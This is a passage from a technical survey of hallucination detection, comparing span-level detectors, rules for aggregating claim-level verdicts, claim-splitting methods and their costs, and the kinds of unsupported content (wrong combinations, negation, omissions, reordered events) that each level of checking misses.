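Huang and Lane compared five direct detectors on six tasks, including summarization, question answering and translation. In the table, FAVA is a model trained on artificial errors, and LettuceDetect is an encoder trained on RAGTruth's human labels.

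| Detector | Average F1 for words | Spread across tasks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA encoder | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| FAVA | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini, from a prompt | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth have averages that are raised by their scores on the tasks RAGTruth covers. GPT-5-mini was best on the other three tasks and its scores varied much less, so it is the safer choice for a new kind of text.

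On RAGTruth, small trained models score well above prompted ones. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the F1 of its marked spans as the reward. When an attempt scored poorly, a larger teacher model pointed out faults in the reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer. The trained model reached an F1 of 63.3%, against 51.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 42.9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 found 71% of the unsupported text, but only 31% of what it marked was unsupported.

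In their results, reinforcement learning made the model better at locating hallucinations but hardly any better at detecting whether an answer contained one. Its F1 rose from 58.7% to 63.3% for spans and from 84.7% to 84.8% for whole answers.

Kovács and colleagues extended direct marking to computer code and the output of software tools. They had a language model change a few words in correct answers, so they knew the exact position of each error. Their 2-billion-parameter detector scored an F1 of 0.87 on altered answers about software documentation and 0.82 on Wikipedia, but 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the errors were not planted. They had trained the detector on all three kinds of data, so planted errors are probably easier to find.

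On answers containing code, the detector scored 0.60, and the best general language model scored 0.22. General models tended to flag correct new code as unsupported because it did not appear in the existing files. A bug fix has to contain something new, so the verifier must check whether the change follows from the user's request. A detector trained only on documents has not learned to do that.

### How precisely can anyone mark an error?

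Span scores are hard to compare because people disagree about boundaries. If the reference marks "on Tuesday" and the detector marks only "Tuesday", the overlap is 0.7, but a measure that requires exact boundaries gives zero. Belikova and Rykov studied 154 English answers, each marked by about eleven annotators. They compared each annotator's spans with the words that most of the others had marked. The average overlap was 0.56 and the F1 for exact spans was 0.29, so a detector could match a careful human on this data and still score poorly.

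They propose a measure that gives full credit for any prediction inside a marked span, so "Tuesday" would count as correct. In their test, marking a single character in each reference span earned a perfect score while covering only 3% of the unsupported text, so they recommend reporting an overlap measure as well.

Even F1 scores for the same detector can differ between papers. Huang and Lane report an F1 of 0.83 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's question answering, while Dong and colleagues report an F1 of 64.4% for its large version on almost the same answers. The two papers probably average over answers in different ways. Neither score is comparable with the arc model's word scores on XSum, because the data and the error rate also differ.

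Imprecise spans can still be useful for choosing between answers. In an experiment in *RAGTruth* (2024), two language models each answered the same 450 questions. Picking an answer at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and picking the one in which a detector marked fewer spans lowered it to 41.1%. For 328 of the questions, the detector marked nothing in at least one answer, and among those answers the rate was 19.3%. The remaining hallucinations were probably the subtler ones, because the study's detectors found evident errors more reliably.

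## Combining many small verdicts, and whether finer units improve accuracy

A detector that judges an output piece by piece needs an aggregation rule to turn the separate verdicts into one decision or score for the whole text. By definition, a text with even one unsupported statement contains a hallucination, so a strict rule flags the text if any piece is judged unsupported. But verifiers make mistakes, and under this rule a single mistake can get a fully supported text flagged. Many detectors therefore average the verdicts, but the average can stay high when one error sits among many supported statements.

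### Aggregation rules

Suppose an output has *n* units, and *p*ᵢ is the verifier's probability that the source entails unit *i*. The table lists the main rules for combining these probabilities and some work that uses them, including *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), which both study how best to split a claim. The last column shows the result of each rule for 20 units, where 19 score 0.98 and one scores 0.10.

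| Rule | Formula | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any unit fails | Supported only if every *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*, for a threshold *t* | Goyal and Durrett in 2021; Lu and colleagues; Magomere and colleagues for short texts | Reject |
| Minimum | minᵢ *p*ᵢ | Sinha | 0.10 |
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ | Goyal and Durrett in 2020 | 0.94 |
| Best source match, then mean | (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxᵈ *N*(*d*, *s*ᵢ) | Falke and colleagues; the simpler version of SummaC | 0.94 |
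| Harmonic mean | *n* / Σ (1/*p*ᵢ) | Magomere and colleagues for long responses | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean with a cut-off | 0 if any unit scores 0 or less, otherwise (Π scoreᵢ)^(1/*n*) | HallDetect | 0.87 |

The first two rules give the same decisions at the same threshold, because every unit passes exactly when the lowest-scoring one does. The minimum also gives a score for ranking outputs.

The harmonic and geometric means give low scores more weight than the ordinary mean does, but one low score may still not be enough to reject a text. If 19 of 20 units score 0.98 and the threshold is 0.5, the remaining unit has to score below about 0.05 for the harmonic mean to reject the text, and below about one in 700,000 for the geometric mean to do so. HallDetect's cut-off therefore matters more than its geometric mean. Its scores subtract contradiction from entailment, so one confident contradiction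 can trigger the cut-off. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this rule for auditing, where they consider a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm.

A mean is used to estimate how much of a text is supported, and a strict rule to determine whether the text contains any hallucination. TriQua, a system that checks triples with qualifiers, uses both. It scores a biography by the share of units that are supported, but when it labels a claim as supported or not, it rejects the claim if any unit fails.

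### What happens with 20 units

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of supported units and its mistakes are independent. A faultless text with *n* units then passes the strict rule with probability 0.98ⁿ. The rule therefore flags about 10% of faultless texts with five units, 33% of those with 20, and 87% of those with 100. To flag only 5% of faultless 20-unit texts, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one supported unit in 400.

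With yes-or-no verdicts, one failed unit in 20 leaves a mean of 0.95. A user could set the threshold above 0.95, but that is just the strict rule again. A threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 tolerates one failure and rejects a text only if at least two units fail. If the verifier also catches 80% of unsupported units, the two settings compare as follows:

| Rule | Faultless texts flagged | Texts with one unsupported unit flagged |
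|---|---|---|
| At least one unit fails | 33% | 86% |
| At least two units fail | 6% | 27% |

Tolerating one failure removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses nearly three quarters of the texts with a single error. The strict rule's 86% slightly overstates its performance, because six of those percentage points come from texts where the verifier misses the real error and flags a supported unit instead. The decision about the text is then correct, but the reader is pointed to the wrong place.

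Goyal and Durrett found in 2020 that taking the minimum of the arc scores was unstable, although the minimum fits their definition better than the mean does. The probable reason is that errors on single arcs add up. On their own test data, the model wrongly rejected about 7% of entailed arcs. If those mistakes were independent, a strict rule that flags a sentence when any arc is rejected would flag about 35% of faultless sentences with six arcs. The 2021 model still used the strict rule. Its best version was trained on human labels, which may have made its verdicts on single arcs more reliable, though Goyal and Durrett do not give this as a reason for using the rule.

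### When the verifier's mistakes are related

Mistakes on units from the same text are rarely independent. If an arc model does not recognize "applauded" as a correct synonym, it may reject all the arcs linking it to the subject, the object and the day. Suppose the 20 units form five groups of four, and the units in each group always fail together. The verifier makes as many mistakes as before, but they fall on fewer texts, so the strict rule flags about 10% of faultless texts instead of 33%. If all 20 units always failed together, it would flag only 2%.

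Wrong verdicts distort the mean more when they occur in groups. A faultless text with one wrongly rejected group of units scores 0.80, lower than the 0.95 for a text with one real error and no false alarms. Splitters can create such groups by repeating the same information in several units. When Liu and colleagues stopped merging repeated units, TriQua's average error on biographies rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the language model.

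Having several chances to catch an error also helps less when the verifier's mistakes are correlated. If an error affects three units and the verifier has an independent 80% chance of catching it in each, it will catch at least one 99% of the time. If the units share the same misleading wording, so that the verifier either catches all three or misses all three, the chance stays at 80%.

### Aggregation rules compared on summaries

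Laban and colleagues compared rules for combining sentence scores on their benchmark of news summaries. They scored each summary sentence by its best match in the source and varied only the combining rule. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the mean, 68.8% with the minimum and 69.1% with the maximum. The maximum did slightly better than the minimum even though it uses only the score of the best-supported sentence and should miss errors in the others.

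The maximum performs well, which suggests that this benchmark is a weak test of aggregation. Most of its summaries have three sentences or fewer, and all the rules give the same score to a one-sentence summary. Sentences in the same summary may also tend to be good or bad together. The test therefore supports using the mean for short summaries judged by an imperfect verifier, but it provides little evidence about a response with 30 claims.

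The choice mattered much more on the source side, where averaging over all source sentences instead of taking the best match lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 62.8%. This makes sense because a summary sentence needs support from only some part of the article.

### Errors made by the splitter

Smaller units are simpler to check, so a verifier should judge them more reliably. But splitting a text improves accuracy on the whole only if the pieces keep the original meaning, the verifier does better on them, and that gain outweighs the extra chances for false alarms.

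Splitting a text into pieces can change its meaning. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of splitting error, which Liu and colleagues list as omitted context, ambiguity, over-decomposition and altered meaning. The table illustrates them, with refund and software examples adapted from Liu and colleagues' instructions for judging splits and a date example from Magomere and colleagues.

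| Error | Original text | Piece after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Customers get a full refund if they cancel within a week. | Customers get a full refund. |
| Ambiguity | Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan. The next day, she criticised Dee Park's plan. | She criticised Dee Park's plan. |
| Over-splitting | A sentence that mentions 12 February 2025 | 12 February 2025 is a date. |
| Altered meaning | The software update could fix the bug. | The software update fixes the bug. |

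A supported text can fail the check if splitting it into pieces removes context or changes the meaning. For example, if the output and the source give the same condition for a refund, a careful verifier should still reject a piece that leaves the condition out. Ambiguity can also let an error through. If a piece says "she", the source may support it for a different woman than the one the output meant.

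Splitting an output too finely produces trivial pieces, which raise the mean if the verifier accepts them, while adding no useful information about the output. But under the strict rule, each trivial piece is another chance for a false alarm. A verifier could even be correct to reject "12 February 2025 is a date", because that follows from background knowledge rather than from the source.

Splitting errors affect few of the extracted facts, but they add up over a long text. In Liu and colleagues' test on long answers, between 2% and 9% of the extracted facts contained a reference that a reader could not resolve without the original text, depending on the splitting system and the judging model. If 2% of facts are defective, about a third of texts with 20 facts contain at least one defective fact, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

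Even good splitters disagree about how many claims a sentence contains. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits of 277 sentences with those of human annotators. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of them. In the other 211, the claims were very similar, with an average word overlap of 0.88. Even if every verdict is correct, these differences can change the mean of the verdicts, though they don't affect a strict rule that requires every claim to be supported.

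### Are smaller claims easier to verify?

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifiers do best on the smallest claims. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of simple facts it contains, so a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. They started with single facts from biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI and merged claims in pairs until some contained 16 facts. They also split single facts into smaller pieces, some of them trivial, such as "String exists", where *String* is the title of a poetry collection.

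Different verifiers did best at different claim sizes. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, given retrieved passages as evidence, was most confident on claims with two facts rather than one. Confidence is the absolute difference between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", and it correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across the verifiers, claim sizes and sources that Lu and colleagues tried.

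Some of the effect of claim size may come from how the claims were built. A merged claim is true only if all its facts are true, so larger claims are more often false. A verifier that tends to answer "false" will therefore score higher on them, even if it is no better at checking them. Even so, the result doesn't support the assumption that the smallest possible claim is always best.

Lu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small policy that decides, claim by claim, whether a language model should split it again. The policy was rewarded when the resulting pieces raised the verifier's confidence. Accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting methods, but this comparison does not show that splitting a claim is better than leaving it whole.

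Rewarding a verifier's confidence can also backfire, because the verifier can be confidently wrong. When Magomere and colleagues applied Lu and colleagues' method to long responses from Microsoft Copilot, it produced fewer than two pieces per response. It approved 94% of the supported responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. Lu and colleagues had trained and tested it on much shorter texts.

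### Training the splitter

Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter itself instead of a policy for when to use it. Their splitter, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, works through each sentence in four steps:

1. It finds the part that someone could check against evidence.
2. It replaces pronouns and other unclear references, using the surrounding sentences.
3. It identifies relations that the pieces must preserve, such as causes, comparisons and negations.
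4. It writes the separate claims.

The model first learned from examples written by a much larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for splits that led the verifier, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of qualities such as keeping necessary qualifiers.

The table shows averages over six test settings, which range from single sentences to the long Copilot responses. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. The first three splitters use the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different prompts.

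| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| New prompt, no training | 7.8 | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| New prompt with training | 8.1 | 71.4% | 71.8% |

FActScore's prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the trained splitter and gave the worst results. The contrast was greatest for multi-sentence passages by ChatGPT, where the prompt produced 17.6 claims per passage and the splitter produced 4.3. Balanced accuracy was 61.6% with the prompt and 81.6% with the splitter. In this test, one failed claim was enough to reject a whole passage, so the extra claims probably lowered accuracy by causing more false alarms, though worse claims could have the same effect. Human annotators found that FActScore's claims covered the sentences' content well but overlapped heavily.

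The experiment shows that fewer, better pieces beat many overlapping ones, but it has no whole-text baseline, so it does not show whether the same verifier would have done as well without splitting. When the researchers trained the model only for correct formatting and accurate verdicts, the number of pieces it produced on biography sentences fell from 2.0 to 1.5 per text. Its macro F1 there was 72.7%, almost as high as the full method's 73.2% with 2.4 pieces. On another dataset, though, this training made it worse than the untrained model.

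A splitter that suits one verifier may not suit another. When the trained splitter was paired with a different verifier, ClearCheck, its macro F1 on the Copilot responses fell from 59.2% to 18.7%. Magomere and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of claims, over 30 per response, and to ClearCheck's tendency to reject claims with high confidence. Claim scores are combined with a harmonic mean, so a few confident rejections pull down the response's score even if the other claims pass.

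### Separate evidence for each claim

Splitting a claim can help a verifier find evidence as well as judge it. A search based on a long claim may return documents about only one part of it, while a search for each part can cover them all. *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of numerical claims, found that turning a claim into separate questions improved verification, especially when the claim was partly right. It attributes the improvement to better evidence retrieval. This advantage mostly disappears when a detector already has the source, as it does when checking a summary of one article.

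Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, separated the effect of evidence from the effect of splitting claims. They used 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events, divided into 1,169 sub-claims. For each sub-claim, human annotators chose a verdict and marked the relevant sentences in news articles. The language model Qwen3-14B then decided whether the full claim was true or false. This part of the test excluded claims without a settled verdict.

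| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, separate evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, separate evidence for each | 0.549 |

The best arrangement scored 0.063 higher than checking the whole claim, but it gave the model separate evidence and the correct verdict for each sub-claim, and a deployed system would have neither. The model scored below the whole-claim baseline when it had separate evidence without the verdicts, perhaps because short excerpts lose context that it needs. With correct verdicts but the same evidence repeated for each sub-claim, the gain was 0.023, which was too small to rule out chance.

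Akhter and colleagues also had Qwen predict the verdicts on the sub-claims. With separate evidence, macro F1 was 0.596, but this varied by about 0.04 between runs, so it may not be a real improvement over 0.564. With repeated evidence, macro F1 fell to 0.434. Wrong intermediate verdicts seem to do the most harm when the model is given the full evidence again for every sub-claim.

The type of mistake mattered too. A graph-based verifier was less accurate than Qwen on sub-claims but led to a similar final score when each sub-claim had separate evidence. It labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with Qwen's 16%, so it gave the final model fewer confident but wrong signals. However, its scores varied widely between runs, and it almost never detected a false sub-claim.

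On two other datasets, the model received sub-claims with repeated evidence and no verdicts. Macro F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, where the drop could be due to chance. Repeating the evidence makes the prompt longer without adding information, which may explain some of the loss. All three datasets concern the truth of public claims, and results may differ for summaries checked against one article.

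### Whole and split claims compared directly

When the source is available and the verifier is strong, splitting a short claim has not reliably improved accuracy. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues split the claims in their benchmark into simple facts, usually two to four per claim, and rejected a claim if any of its facts was judged unsupported. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, while some specialised verifiers improved and others got worse. They advise against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

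Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with TriQua on ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims, each with evidence. About 62% of the claims come from LLM-AggreFact. Each language model judged the claims whole, after seeing a few worked examples, and also did both the splitting and the verifying for TriQua. Each pair of figures lists the whole-claim result first and the TriQua result second.

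| Model | Macro F1 | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2% / 85.9% | 77.6% / 78.0% | 97.4% / 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6% / 83.5% | 80.8% / 73.4% | 96.4% / 96.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2% / 82.7% | 77.5% / 71.7% | 97.5% / 96.9% |
| GLM-5 | 83.7% / 81.9% | 72.9% / 70.9% | 97.8% / 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% / 82.3% | 80.4% / 72.7% | 93.8% / 94.7% |

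All five models did better when they judged the whole claim, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. As expected, the strict rule led TriQua to approve fewer supported claims with four of the models, but it caught hardly any more unsupported ones. The models already rejected at least 94% of unsupported claims without splitting. Their main weakness was rejecting too many supported claims, which a stricter procedure could do little to fix.

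The labels exaggerate TriQua's disadvantage. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the label and the whole-claim verdict were "supported" but TriQua disagreed. They judged that TriQua had found a real flaw in the original claim, such as overstated evidence, in 23 cases and was too strict in 20. Four cases came from a bad split or a badly represented fact, and three had other causes, such as a typing error. The researchers were judging their own system and checked disagreements in only one direction, so the result does not prove that TriQua is better overall. It does suggest that, when a strong model does the splitting, overly strict verdicts on small details are a bigger problem than claims damaged by splitting or representation.

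Hu and colleagues had also found that splitting can reduce accuracy on short claims when the verifier is strong. Liu and colleagues attribute this to extraction errors that carry through to the final verdict. The evidence for splitting is better when the output is longer or the verifier weaker. Checking summaries sentence by sentence helped in all of Laban and colleagues' comparisons, and GauntletScore's gains were larger over a weak component than over a strong one. A single sentence is often short enough for a current model to check in one judgement, so splitting it further adds chances for error without making the task much easier.

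### Cost and speed

Laban and colleagues timed several detectors on the same graphics card, using 503 news articles with an average of 33 sentences each. The times per document below are calculated from the detectors' speeds.

| Detector | Documents per minute | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 13,900 | 4 ms |
| NLI on the whole source and output | 6,200 | 10 ms |
| Dependency arcs (2020 model) | 755 | 79 ms |
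| SummaC, simpler version | 435 | 138 ms |
| SummaC, histogram version | 433 | 139 ms |
| QuestEval (compares answers to questions) | 23 | 2.6 s |

Checking arcs took about eight times as long as whole-output NLI, although the arc model encodes the two texts only once. Much of the extra time probably comes from the grammatical parser. For a 33-sentence article, SummaC runs the verifier 33 times per summary sentence, but it took only about 14 times as long as whole-output NLI because short pairs are faster to process. The programs also differ in how efficiently they use the hardware, so small differences in the table mean little.

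Splitting with a language model adds time and expense because the model has to write out the claims before they can be checked. *MiniCheck* puts the total time and cost at two to four times that of judging claims whole, depending on the number of facts. Both increase further if each claim also needs its own search. For the Copilot responses, Magomere and colleagues report 73 claims per response with FActScore's prompt and 31 with their own splitter, each requiring a separate search and verdict.

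HallDetect reduces computation by checking claims with a small NLI model, but an output with ten claims can still need 310 runs. For each claim, the model processes the whole source five times, once for each way of dividing it, so ten claims require the equivalent of 50 full readings. The small model has about a twentieth as many parameters as the language model that extracts the claims, so these checks take roughly as much computation as two or three readings of the source by the larger model. A judge that reads the source once and gives a short answer could use less computation, though one that writes out long reasoning might not. Oukelmoun and colleagues published no running times that would settle this comparison.

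A system can also save money by using an expensive check only where it predicts a higher risk of hallucination. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested this on answers from small language models, using a classifier that predicted the risk from features such as the question's complexity and the answer's length. The classifier sent 40% of the answers to a cheap NLI detector and the rest to more expensive methods. The average cost fell by a factor of about 1.7, but AUC also fell, from 0.688 to 0.634. Guessing scores 0.5, so the detector lost more than a quarter of its advantage over chance.

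## Which errors each level misses

A strict aggregation rule approves an output when the verifier accepts every unit. Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can then approve an output that the source does not support, because the step from the units to the whole is itself an inference. For a source *D* and an output *S* with units *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the argument runs:

1. *D* entails each of *u*₁ … *u*ₙ.
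2. *u*₁ … *u*ₙ together entail *S*.
3. Therefore *D* entails *S*.

The verifier tests only line 1. Line 2 is an assumption about how the text was split. It holds if the units contain all of the output's content, each unit means the same alone as it did in the text, and combining the units adds no meaning.

The argument also holds only under a strict kind of entailment. Under the standard definition, a hypothesis only has to be most likely true, and sentences that are each likely true may be unlikely to all be true together. Suppose that, according to the source, a thousand people each bought one ticket in a raffle with a single winner. For any one of them, "this person lost" is almost certainly true, so a verifier could accept a thousand such sentences one by one. Together they imply that nobody won, which contradicts the source. Korman and colleagues' stricter test avoids this result by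 rejecting each of the thousand sentences.

### Correct facts in a wrong combination

In the running source, Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan, so the output "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan" is unsupported even though each of its arcs matches something in the source. The notation for events shows why. Leaving out first names, the three arcs read separately as

- ∃*e* (Praising(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, Reed))
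- ∃*e* ∃*x* (Praising(*e*) ∧ Theme(*e*, *x*) ∧ Plan(*x*))
- ∃*x* (Plan(*x*) ∧ Of(*x*, Park))

All three are true. But the sentence says

∃*e* ∃*x* (Praising(*e*) ∧ Agent(*e*, Reed) ∧ Theme(*e*, *x*) ∧ Plan(*x*) ∧ Of(*x*, Park))

Here a single *x* has to be both Park's plan and the plan Reed praised. The separate statements can refer to different plans, and the source contains two.

Goyal and Durrett's definition allows this reading. Their model encodes the whole sentence, so it could still reject the reading, but its automatic training labels mark copied arcs like these as entailed.

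Checking a larger unit catches this error but misses a similar one spread across two units. A sentence checker tests "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan" as one claim and can reject it. If the output instead reads "Ann Reed praised a plan. The plan was Dee Park's", the source again supports each sentence separately.

Checking dependency arcs can miss a wrong combination of details when no single arc contains it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin participated in the Apollo 11 mission on 16 July 1969 and landed on the Moon. They launched on that date and landed four days later. A parser would probably attach the date only to "participated", while a reader applies it to the landing too.

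Models that read the whole source and output at once also miss errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues gave four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole articles and summaries and had them describe each error in words. The models missed four kinds of error, one of which was badly combined facts. In one case, the word "groundbreaking" described a Japanese asteroid mission in the article, but described the research that followed in the summary.

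### Negation and quantifiers

One limitation Goyal and Durrett list is that their arcs do not mark negation or quantity, so the encoder has to supply both. For example, the source might read "Some councillors praised the plan" and the output "All councillors praised the plan". The word "all" depends on "councillors" through a determiner arc, one of the eight types the detector ignores. The remaining arcs, from "praised" to "councillors" and from "praised" to "plan", are the same in both sentences, so the trained model can detect the difference only through its word vectors.

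The detector checks the arc for "not", but in "Ann Reed did not praise Bo Lind's plan" that is only one of six arcs, and the other five are the same as in the true sentence without "not". If the model averages its arc scores, reversing the meaning may lower the sentence's score no more than getting a day wrong.

Negation can also make a supported sentence fail an arc-level check. If the source says that Lind's plan met with no criticism, it entails "Nobody criticised Bo Lind's plan". But the arc from "criticised" to "plan", read alone, implies that someone criticised the plan, so a detector that followed the definition of arc entailment literally would reject the sentence.

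Sentences and well-written claims keep words like "not" and "all" next to what they modify, so this difficulty mostly affects arcs. Question-answer pairs can put the negation in the question, as in "What didn't establish something?" from the measles example.

### When is an omission a hallucination?

Goyal and Durrett's model gives a high score to the output "In the morning" when the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging". The source entails every arc in the output, and the model does not score missing arcs. Checking the whole sentence or output would not help, because the fragment makes no claim that could be rejected.

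An omission is normally a fault of coverage, which needs its own measure. Tang and colleagues made this distinction when they combined nine collections of annotated summaries. One collection recorded omissions as errors, but they counted its summaries with omissions as consistent with the source.

An omission produces a hallucination if the shortened text makes a stronger claim than the source. "Customers get a full refund if they cancel within a week" becomes a promise to every customer if the condition is dropped. Dropping "may" or "allegedly" likewise presents a possibility or an allegation as fact. Dropping a day or place from a plain positive statement only makes it weaker, so "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday" still supports "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan". Dropping one from a negative statement makes it stronger. "Ann Reed did not praise the plan on Tuesday" allows that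 she praised it on Monday, but "Ann Reed did not praise the plan" does not. A checker that examines only the remaining text can handle all these cases if it compares each unit with the full source sentence, not just with matching words.

Language models often make the opposite mistake and report harmless omissions as errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their four models to check only the facts in the summary. But when they examined 100 false alarms from each model, the two most common causes were details the summary had left out and facts the source implied without stating.

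### Copied sentences that mislead

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is copied from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 1,600 such summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Annotators found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of them.

One article, about Mount Everest, says that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail but leave thousands of pounds of trash, and that this is why an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and collect waste. One summary omits the trash, so its "That's why" seems to refer to the failed climbs. Another system copied clauses instead of full sentences and put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which makes it seem that they died cleaning up trash, when the article says they died trying to reach the peak.

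| Problem | Share of summaries | Does the source still entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | No |
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% | Yes |
| A linking word or clause connects to the wrong context | 1.1% | No |
| A linking word or clause lacks the context it needs | 10.7% | Yes |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | Yes |

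The two problems that violate entailment affect at most 81 summaries, or about 5%. Most of the 30% is therefore confusing or slanted writing, which an entailment check is not meant to catch. The boundary between the two groups is debatable. Zhang, Wan and Bansal count "He eats an apple" as entailed by "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple" because it is true of John, but a reader who takes "he" to mean Jack will believe something false. The last row is also subjective. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both annotators agreed on only 79.

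Checking sentences or arcs in isolation should miss wrong references and wrong connections that break entailment, and the results mostly support this. On wrong references, scores from Goyal and Durrett's 2020 arc model had a correlation of 0.01 with the human labels, and scores from FactCC, which checks single sentences, had a correlation of −0.04. On wrong connections, the correlations were 0.02 for the arc model and 0.24 for FactCC, but only 18 summaries had this problem.

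Zhang, Wan and Bansal built a detector for these problems, ExtEval, which adds up four checks. To find wrong references, it uses a model that groups the phrases referring to the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary, and it flags any phrase that has changed groups. It reported 32 wrong references, of which 28 were real, just under half of the 60 that human annotators had marked. On all five problems together, ExtEval's correlation with the human labels was 0.54, against 0.05 for the arc model and 0.11 for FactCC. The comparison favours ExtEval because its developers designed it around these five problems.

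### True events in a misleading order

Readers usually assume that a story tells events in the order they happened, and they often assume that earlier events caused later ones. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark to test whether detectors notice when this order is wrong. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The altered version contains only events that took place, but it puts the outing with John first, so that it appears to have provoked the violence.

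The benchmark has 1,303 source texts, which are either transcripts of television series or passages from literature. Each comes with a correct summary and four "lies". GPT-4o-mini listed the events in the correct summary, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text by adding one event at a time, under the instruction that each one happened after the last. The degree of shuffling is

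shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives a degree of 0.1. The easiest lies have a degree between 0.80 and 0.90, and the hardest between 0.05 and 0.15. Human checkers reviewed 200 lies and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

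Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini retell the correct summaries and the lies in other ways, for instance with a flashback. A detector therefore cannot succeed by rejecting every text that departs from the source's sequence. It has to work out when the output claims that each event happened. These are the AUC scores, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | What it judges | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average of four levels |
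|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| SummaC, simpler version | Sentences | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| SummaC, histogram version | Sentences | 0.565 | 0.557 | 0.559 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | Whole text | 0.539 | 0.541 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |

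Because of its design, FActScore gives a lie and a true summary the same score if they contain the same claims, even with a perfect verifier, so a stronger model would not raise the AUC. The two rows for GPT-4o-mini are the best evidence that the unit being checked matters, since the model does 14 points better when it reads the whole text.

The sentence-level detectors seem to do slightly better than guessing, but probably not by detecting the order. ROUGE-1 ignores order and still reaches 0.540, which suggests that the false summaries also differ slightly from the correct ones in wording. AlignScore scores less than three points higher than ROUGE-1.

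Whole-text judges are also far from reliable here, especially when only a few events have moved. Larger models did better, with Qwen3's average rising from 0.509 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.635 at 32 billion. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better than any of these, so 0.642 probably understates how well a whole-text judge can now perform.

Zheng and colleagues' own detector, DoveScore, keeps the small units and adds a check on their order. GPT-4o-mini splits the output into events and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and verifies each one. It then arranges the verified events twice, in the order given by the source and in the order given by the output. With *S*ₑ and *S*_d for the shares of events and descriptions that pass, *S*ₒ for 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two arrangements, and α for the share of facts that are events,

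DoveScore = α × *S*ₑ × *S*ₒ + (1 − α) × *S*_d

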